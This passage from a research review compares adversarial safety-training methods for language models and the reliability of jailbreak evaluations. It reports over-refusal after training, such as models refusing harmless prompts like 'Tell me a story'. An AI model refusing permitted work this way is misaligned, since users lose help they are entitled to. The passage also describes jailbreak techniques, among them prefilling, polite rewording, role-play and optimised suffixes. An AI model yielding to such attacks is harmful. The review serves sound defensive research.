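Each defence worked best against attacks like those in its training. PAP training stopped persuasive rewrites but not suffixes, and CAT did the opposite. CAT, PAP training, DualAT and MixAT all use the same kind of loss, yet the share of requests for which at least one attack succeeded ranged from 77.5% down to 15%. This comparison supports training on attacks better than the CAPO results do, because it varies the training attacks while keeping the kind of loss the same, and it tests each model against many attacks.

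MixAT's broader coverage still came with over-refusal. After training, Zephyr refused about a quarter of the harmless XSTest prompts, and Llama-3-8B refused 60%, up from 2% before training. Adding GCG suffixes made training eight times as expensive.

The PAIR column also conflicts with the earlier results. Xhonneux and colleagues reported that PAIR succeeded 10% of the time against their Zephyr model and 40% or 60% of the time against R2D2 (the paper's text and table disagree). In the retest, CAT did much worse than R2D2. Results for a single attack evidently depend on how the testers run it.

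*MixAT* doesn't include an IPO version, but its attack step doesn't depend on the loss, so CAPO could start from rewritten requests in the same way.

### AdvGame: an attacker that learns

A fixed set of rewriting strategies may miss weaknesses that appear as the model changes. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* therefore trains an attacker and a defender together, in a method called AdvGame. They are separate language models, since a model trained to write jailbreaks would make a poor defender. Each round works as follows:

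1. The attacker receives a harmful or harmless request and writes two disguised versions of it.
2. A judge model discards any version that has lost the original meaning.
3. The defender, which sees only the disguised version, writes two responses to each.
4. The judge compares the two responses. For a harmful request, the winner is the one that better steers the user towards safe information. For a harmless request, it is the more helpful one.
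5. The judge then compares the attacker's two versions by the opposite standard. A disguised harmful request wins if it draws more compliance, and a disguised harmless one wins if it draws more avoidance.
6. Both models train on their winning and losing texts.

Under the rules above, the attacker has to make harmful requests look harmless and harmless ones look harmful. If it were rewarded whenever the defender did badly, it could win by provoking gibberish. Because the defender also trains on harmless requests disguised as harmful ones, refusing everything is a losing strategy.

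The team trained the two models with a DPO loss, with IPO-MD (the online version of IPO that samples from a blended model) and with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that uses a numerical score for each response. For the blend, they used a running average of the model's weights. In the main baseline, Self-RedTeam, one model plays both roles.

| Model and training | ASR, ready-made HarmBench jailbreaks | ASR, role-play (DAN) | ASR, PAIR | ASR, GCG | Refusals of harmless disguised prompts | Arena-Hard |
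|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, before | 31.6% | 36.3% | 45.0% | 61.6% | 0% | 55.5 |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 36.3% | 37.2% | 23.4% | 1.6% | 52.2 |
| AdvGame, IPO | 4.7% | 13.0% | 8.4% | 30.0% | 8.4% | 64.4 |
| AdvGame, DPO | 4.7% | 10.3% | 7.2% | 25.3% | 5.6% | 61.3 |
| AdvGame, GRPO | 14.9% | 31.7% | 15.0% | 32.9% | 6.4% | 51.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, before | 25.0% | 49.3% | 42.5% | 42.8% | 1.2% | 33.6 |
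| Self-RedTeam | 14.9% | 32.3% | 23.7% | 25.3% | 27.2% | 13.6 |
| AdvGame, IPO | 9.6% | 43.3% | 10.3% | 35.3% | 21.2% | 39.2 |
| AdvGame, DPO | 7.4% | 42.0% | 9.1% | 24.4% | 30.1% | 41.0 |
| AdvGame, GRPO | 1.7% | 0.3% | 7.6% | 9.4% | 54.4% | 20.7 |

The IPO version cut PAIR's success rate by more than three-quarters on both models and raised their Arena-Hard scores. IPO and DPO gave similar results on most tests, as expected if the attacks mattered more than the loss. GCG remained a weakness, especially for IPO on Llama. The team deliberately left unreadable suffixes out of the training, so AdvGame's gap in coverage is roughly the reverse of CAT's.

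The comparison with reinforcement learning (GRPO) depends on the model, and only the Qwen result clearly favours IPO. On Qwen, the IPO version was safer than the GRPO version on every test in the table. On Llama, GRPO had by far the lowest attack success rates, but it refused more than half of the harmless disguised prompts and lost over a third of its Arena-Hard score.

Even there, the judge may matter more than the algorithm. GRPO used a judge that scored each response separately, while IPO and DPO used one that compared pairs. When the team switched the DPO version to separate scoring on Qwen, ready-made jailbreaks succeeded 14.1% of the time, almost the same as GRPO's 14.9%.

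Another Qwen experiment tested how much the attacker's learning contributes by training the attacker only to produce prompts in the right format, not to get better at jailbreaking. Ready-made HarmBench jailbreaks then succeeded 5.1% of the time, compared with 4.7% for the full DPO version. On WildJailbreak, a second set of jailbreaks, the rates were 16.6% and 8.5%. The attacker's learning helped, but most of the benefit remained without it. Removing the running average did more harm, raising the two rates to 19.9% and 49.5%. No run trained the defender on undisguised requests alone, so the study doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the disguises and how much from fresh responses and a good judge.

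The size of IPO's target gap is uncertain here too. The team set β, their name for τ, to 0.1 and didn't average over tokens. Their general formula for IPO-MD gives a target of 5 per response with these settings, but the loss they print for AdvGame also multiplies h by β inside the square, which raises the target to 1/(2β²), or 50.

AdvGame is also expensive, with each run using 16 high-end GPUs for up to 48 hours.

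### Whether a pairwise loss can teach refusal

In *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue that DPO is a poor choice for teaching refusals even when the training data includes attacks. They analyse the raw score, or logit, that a model gives to each possible next token. For one token of a safe response and one of a harmful response, a DPO update raises the first score and lowers the second by the same amount, in proportion to σ(−βh). This factor shrinks as h grows, even if h grew only because the harmful token became less likely. DPO can therefore stop reinforcing the refusal while it is still improbable. They also point to the risk of likelihood displacement.

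Zhao and colleagues make the argument for DPO, but most of it applies to IPO as well. IPO's update also moves the two scores by equal and opposite amounts, and it stops at the target gap, regardless of how probable the refusal is. A larger target gap, or averaging over tokens, postpones the stop but doesn't separately raise the refusal's probability. The preferred responses became less likely in Razin and colleagues' IPO runs, which supports this argument.

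Their alternative, dual-objective optimisation for refusal (DOOR), separates the two aims:

L_DOOR = −log π( y_w | x, first k tokens of y_l ) − (2/β) · log σ( −β log( π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ) ).

The first term trains the model to refuse even after the first k tokens of a harmful answer, with k chosen at random. It keeps raising the refusal's probability until the refusal is nearly certain. The second term is the NPO loss. A variant, W-DOOR, gives more weight to tokens such as "cannot" that begin a refusal. The team also added ordinary instructions to the training data to preserve general ability.

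The first term is itself a form of training on attacks. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the start of the model's answer, for example "Step 1: Gather", and lets the model continue. Zhao and colleagues gave the same harmful openings to supervised fine-tuning and DPO, which makes for a useful comparison of losses. These are the attack success rates on Llama-3-8B:

| Training | Prefilling | GCG | AutoDAN | Multi-turn attack |
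|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 54.7% | 30.7% | 19.8% | 52.1% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on refusals | 7.1% | 14.3% | 13.6% | 51.1% |
| DPO | 21.0% | 13.3% | 13.8% | 52.1% |
| DOOR | 5.5% | 9.3% | 9.5% | 48.9% |
| W-DOOR | 3.4% | 9.3% | 8.8% | 44.7% |

When models were trained on the same attack, the choice of loss made a large difference to prefilling, which succeeded about four times as often after DPO as after DOOR. Training models to copy refusals also worked much better than DPO against prefilling, and about as well as DPO against GCG and AutoDAN. The multi-turn attack, which leads up to the harmful request over several messages, worked nearly as well as before against most of the models. None of the models had trained on such conversations.

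These results are evidence against the strong claim that the loss hardly matters, at least for DPO. IPO wasn't among the baselines, and its performance would probably depend on the target gap. An IPO loss with an extra term for the refusal's likelihood would be close to DOOR's design.

### Fixed jailbreak prompts in the safety pairs

The least resource-intensive way to include attacks is to write them into the safety pairs before training starts. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues did this with DPO on Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models that their developers had already safety-trained. The researchers held out nine attack styles and three harmful topics for testing. Attack success rates on these fell by 10 to 30 percentage points. For three of the four models, most of the gain came from the first 2,000 pairs.

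Using more attack styles added little. The team trained with between one and twelve styles and found that the number of pairs mattered more than the number of styles. *MixAT* seems to show the opposite, but it combined rewrites with embedding attacks and also tested against optimised suffixes, while the DPO study trained and tested almost entirely on templates or rewrites in readable text. Adding another template probably teaches a model less than adding another kind of attack.

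The DPO study also didn't train a comparison model on the same number of harmful requests without templates, so the improvement could come partly from extra safety training of any kind. Its tests used only ready-made prompts, which ordinary IPO resisted in the Falcon study. They don't show how well a model trained on templates would resist GCG or PAIR.

Over-refusal varied widely between models. The 70-billion-parameter Llama refused more than 20% of OR-Bench's harmless prompts after training on nearly 4,000 pairs. The 8-billion-parameter Llama's refusal rate stayed stable with that many pairs, but after training on 50,000 examples it refused up to 35% of the main set and 70% of the harder one. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen's refusal rate did not rise in this way even with 100,000.

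## Whether low attack success rates show robustness

A low attack success rate (ASR) can mean that a model is robust, but it can also mean that the attacks were weak, the judge missed harmful answers or the test was too small. These three problems affect how much the published IPO results can show.

### Direct requests, fixed lists and fitted attacks

A direct request shows whether a model refuses when nobody tries to trick it. A fixed list of jailbreaks shows whether it also resists disguised requests written earlier, usually for other models. In a fitted attack, a program tries prompts on the model under test and revises them based on the results, so it can find weaknesses specific to that model. Researchers have tested IPO in all three ways, but they have never used all three on the same model after ordinary IPO training.

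| Test | Where IPO faced it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Direct requests | Suan study; Falcon 11B on ALERT's plain prompts | Weak on most of the Suan models, nearly perfect on Falcon |
| Fixed jailbreaks | Falcon 11B on ALERT's attacks; AdvGame | Nearly perfect on Falcon, large improvement with AdvGame |
| Fitted attacks | Ordinary IPO against GCG; CAPO and AdvGame against several attacks | Almost no effect from ordinary IPO, large improvements from the adversarial versions |

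Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, shows how to compare the evidence from such tests. Suppose an attack breaks 90% of weakly defended models and 10% of robust ones. If it fails against a model, the odds that the model is robust rise ninefold. A weaker test might use prompts that draw harmful answers 0.1% of the time from a risky model and 0.05% of the time from a safer one. About 4,400 of those prompts would have to fail to provide as much evidence. An attack that works equally well on both kinds of model provides no evidence when it fails.

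ALERT's attacks show a clear difference between Falcon before and after safety training, but they may not distinguish a model that would resist GCG from one that wouldn't, because the prompts never change.

### Chat templates, grammar and politeness

A chat product wraps each message in a chat template, a set of markers that show where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. Xhonneux and colleagues found that earlier evaluations used the template in safety tests but not in usefulness tests. A model could therefore score well on general knowledge and still refuse ordinary questions in conversation.

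With the template on, the original Zephyr refused none of 5,700 MMLU questions, but it refused 217 after CAT and 308 after R2D2. The CAPO models did well, with Gemma refusing none and Phi-3 refusing two.

Another problem is that most requests in HarmBench and AdvBench are commands that begin with words like "Tell me" or "Give instructions", so a model can learn to refuse commands in general. The R2D2 model refused to explain how to build a bomb, but it also refused "Tell me a story". It answered both requests when they began with "Could you please". It also refused 23 of 40 harmless commands written in HarmBench's style.

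Xhonneux and colleagues then reworded HarmBench's harmful requests politely and measured how often each model complied:

| Model | Before | CAPO | CAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 5% | 10% | 0% |
| Phi-3 | 25% | 0% | 10% |

After CAPO, Gemma complied with polite requests twice as often. If this test used 40 requests, like the team's other tests, the rise is from two to four and could easily be chance. Still, the same training cut GCG's success rate on Gemma by three-quarters but brought no visible improvement against polite requests.

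Attack success rates (ASRs) also depend on details of the attack software. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) ran GCG on Llama-3.1-8B with several reasonable choices of template, numerical precision and allowed tokens. GCG's ASR ranged from 71% to 85%, and it fell to 47% when they left out the system prompt. Many of the reported differences between preference losses are smaller than this variation, so ASRs from separate papers can't be used to rank the methods.

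### How reliable the judges are

Developers usually validate an automatic judge by comparing its verdicts with human ratings on a held-out set of responses. Llama Guard and the HarmBench classifier both agreed well with human ratings on such sets. But a model that is under attack or has been trained in a new way may produce responses unlike any in the validation set.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested four judges, including Llama Guard 3 and the HarmBench classifier, on human-labelled responses from four open models to direct requests and four other attacks. The judges' average accuracy was below 60% on a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, where guessing would be right half the time. The HarmBench classifier was right only 45% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B's responses to direct requests.

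The team labelled only responses that another judge had already marked as harmful, which removed most of the plain refusals, so these figures don't mean that judges get nearly half of all responses wrong. People rated 1,437 of those 6,642 responses as harmful, or 22% (the paper attaches the percentages to the wrong groups). The audit therefore tests how judges handle difficult cases and can't measure how many harmful responses the first judge missed.

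Evasive answers are hard to score because harmless and harmful ones can differ only slightly. On the audit's five-point scale, a response that seems to engage but avoids helping counts as harmless, while one that gives some useful information among many caveats counts as harmful. Incoherent text can mislead a judge in either direction. Xhonneux and colleagues scored the in-context attack by hand because some garbled output confused the classifier, and in the politeness test they found several unsafe answers that it had marked as safe. Beyer and colleagues cite the opposite error for "circuit breaker" models, which are trained to produce nonsense when a request is unsafe. Judges wrongly marked these models' responses as harmful more often than other models'.

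Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found in *Know Thy Judge* that changing the style of responses could raise the share of harmful ones that a judge missed by up to 24 percentage points. Preference training changes a model's style, so a judge may be more accurate on one method's responses than on another's. Beyer and colleagues compared two popular judges on more than five million responses and found that the judges' disagreement varied by up to 24% from model to model, even among models derived from Mistral 7B.

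Errors like these can reverse a ranking. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) cites a jailbreak test in which a rule-based judge gave attack success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge gave 64% and 36%.

Even a judge that treats every model alike can hide differences. Suppose it catches 90% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. If the true ASR is p, the measured one is

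0.9p + 0.05(1 − p).

True rates of 2% and 10% then become 6.7% and 13.5%, so a fivefold difference looks like a twofold one.

Judge error probably doesn't explain Falcon's result. If Llama Guard had missed half of the harmful responses, the true ASR would be about 0.14% instead of 0.07%. It would have had to miss nearly all of them to hide a serious failure rate. The Suan ranking is more vulnerable to judge error, because Cherednichenko and Klypa don't name the judge that measured harm. A judge that counts evasive answers as harmful would penalise IPO more than DPO if the DPO models mostly refused outright, as their high over-refusal rates suggest.

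### What 40 requests can show

Beyer and colleagues report that GCG, at its default settings, needs about 256,000 forward passes through the model per request. Xhonneux and colleagues used only 40 requests because the attack takes so much compute.

If an attack succeeds on a share p of all similar requests, the chance of seeing no successes in n independent requests is (1 − p)^n. The usual two-sided 95% interval (Clopper–Pearson) extends up to the p at which this chance falls to 2.5%:

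p = 1 − 0.025^(1/n).

For n = 40, that is 8.8%. GCG never succeeded against Phi-3 after CAPO, but its true success rate could be nearly 9%.

| IPO result | Successes | ASR | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, ordinary IPO, GCG | 27 of 40 | 67.5% | 51% to 81% |
| Gemma, CAPO, GCG | 7 of 40 | 17.5% | 7% to 33% |
| Phi-3, CAPO, GCG | 0 of 40 | 0% | 0% to 9% |
| Falcon 11B, ALERT's attacks | About 22 of 31,000 | 0.07% | 0.04% to 0.11% |

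The two Gemma intervals are far apart, so 40 requests were enough to show that CAPO beat ordinary IPO there, but too few to show that an ASR is close to zero. Kaur calculates that ruling out a rate of 1% with a 5% chance of error takes 299 requests without a success. With the stricter two-sided interval, it takes 368, and ruling out 0.1% takes about 3,700.

The Falcon interval is narrow, but it applies only to prompts like ALERT's. Those 31,000 prompts use four types of attack, so they are not independent tests of the model. Adding more of them would make the estimate more precise without showing how the model would do against GCG.

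The sampling error in the Suan study is harder to work out. With one response to each of MaliciousInstruct's 100 prompts, every attack success rate would be a whole percentage, yet Cherednichenko and Klypa report rates such as 10.9%. They may have averaged several responses to each prompt. That would reduce the noise from random sampling, but the test would still cover only 100 requests.

### One success in many attempts

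An attacker can try several methods and needs only one to work, so a worst-case measure counts a request as broken if any attack succeeds on it. Xhonneux and colleagues report a separate ASR for each attack, which is enough to put limits on the worst-case rate. That rate is lowest if the attacks all succeeded on the same requests and highest if they succeeded on different ones. The figures below cover GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR and the in-context attack.

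| Model | Average ASR over the four attacks | Requests broken by at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, CAPO | 8.8% | 17.5% to 35% |
| Gemma, CAT | 6.3% | 15% to 25% |
| Phi-3, CAPO | 4.4% | 17.5% |
| Phi-3, CAT | 11.9% | 40% to 47.5% |

For Phi-3 with CAPO, three of the four attacks never worked, so the worst case is four times the average. The MixAT tests counted worst-case failures directly and showed a similar pattern for CAT.

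Repeated attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. PAIR can try up to 60 prompts for each request. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses and its errors are independent, 60 attempts have a 45% chance of producing an apparent success against a model that never complies. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found this problem with Best-of-N, an attack that may sample thousands of responses. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest ASR before correction for false positives and the lowest afterwards. A worst-case score is therefore useful only if people check the apparent successes.

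Training can also make a model look more robust to a standard attack than it is. Many attacks, including GCG and AutoDAN, search for a prompt that makes the model begin with a set phrase such as "Sure, here". Beyer and colleagues found that several safety-trained models, including ones trained with CAT, were very unlikely to begin that way even when the request was harmless. They suspect that the training data contained similar openings. CAPO used the same HarmBench training data as CAT, so some of its resistance to GCG may come from avoiding that phrase.

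Xhonneux and colleagues did run one more demanding test, a published method called the simple adaptive attack, which succeeded on every request against the original Phi-3 and on none after CAPO. But they used the commands its inventors had published and did not adapt the attack to CAPO. Beyer and colleagues recount that when researchers have adapted attacks to a particular model or defence, success rates have often been very high, and defences that looked strong against standard attacks have proved brittle.

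### A fair test of IPO against RLHF

No published experiment compares IPO with a well-built RLHF baseline under fitted attacks. Such an experiment could run as follows:

1. Start both methods from the same fine-tuned model and give them the same safety pairs and harmless data. Fit RLHF's reward model to those pairs, so that it isn't an off-the-shelf model trained for something else.
2. Train each method at several strengths, varying the target gap for IPO and the KL weight for RLHF. Give both the same effort in tuning, and repeat the training with several random seeds.
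3. From each method, choose a model that refuses about 5% of harmless prompts, with the chat template on. The 1,320 harmless prompts that the Suan study took from OR-Bench would measure this to within about 1.2 percentage points. XSTest's 250 would give a margin of 2.7.
4. Attack each chosen model separately with the same budget, and let the attackers revise their methods once they know how the model was trained. Use new requests in varied wording, including polite ones, and sample responses as a real chat product would.
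5. Count a request as broken if any attack succeeds. Have people check the judge's verdicts, including some of the responses it marked as harmless, without knowing which model wrote them. Beyer and colleagues suggest checking about 100 responses for each new method.

The number of requests depends on the difference the test has to detect. For true ASRs of p₁ and p₂, the standard approximation for each model is

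n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

| True ASRs of the two models | Requests needed |
|---|---|
| 10% and 35% | 40 |
| 10% and 20% | About 200 |
| 10% and 15% | About 680 |
| 1% and 2% | About 2,300 |

A test with 40 requests can reliably detect only a very large difference. HarmBench's 400 would be enough to tell an attack success rate of 10% from one of 20%, but the researchers would need to combine several benchmarks to tell 10% from 15%. Judge errors raise the number of requests needed. With the judge described earlier, which catches 90% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, telling 10% from 15% takes about 1,140 requests. Comparing the two models request by request would usually reduce that number, because both face the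 same requests and some requests are more likely than others to draw a harmful response from either model.

Running GCG on 680 requests against two models would take about 350 million forward passes. The worst-case count needs only one successful attack per request, so the researchers could start with the attacks that need less compute and run GCG only on the requests on which those attacks fail, keeping the same order for both models.

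A third model, trained with online IPO on preferences from the RLHF reward model, would help explain any difference. If it did as well as RLHF and both beat ordinary IPO, the advantage would come from scoring fresh responses, and developers could keep using IPO's loss.
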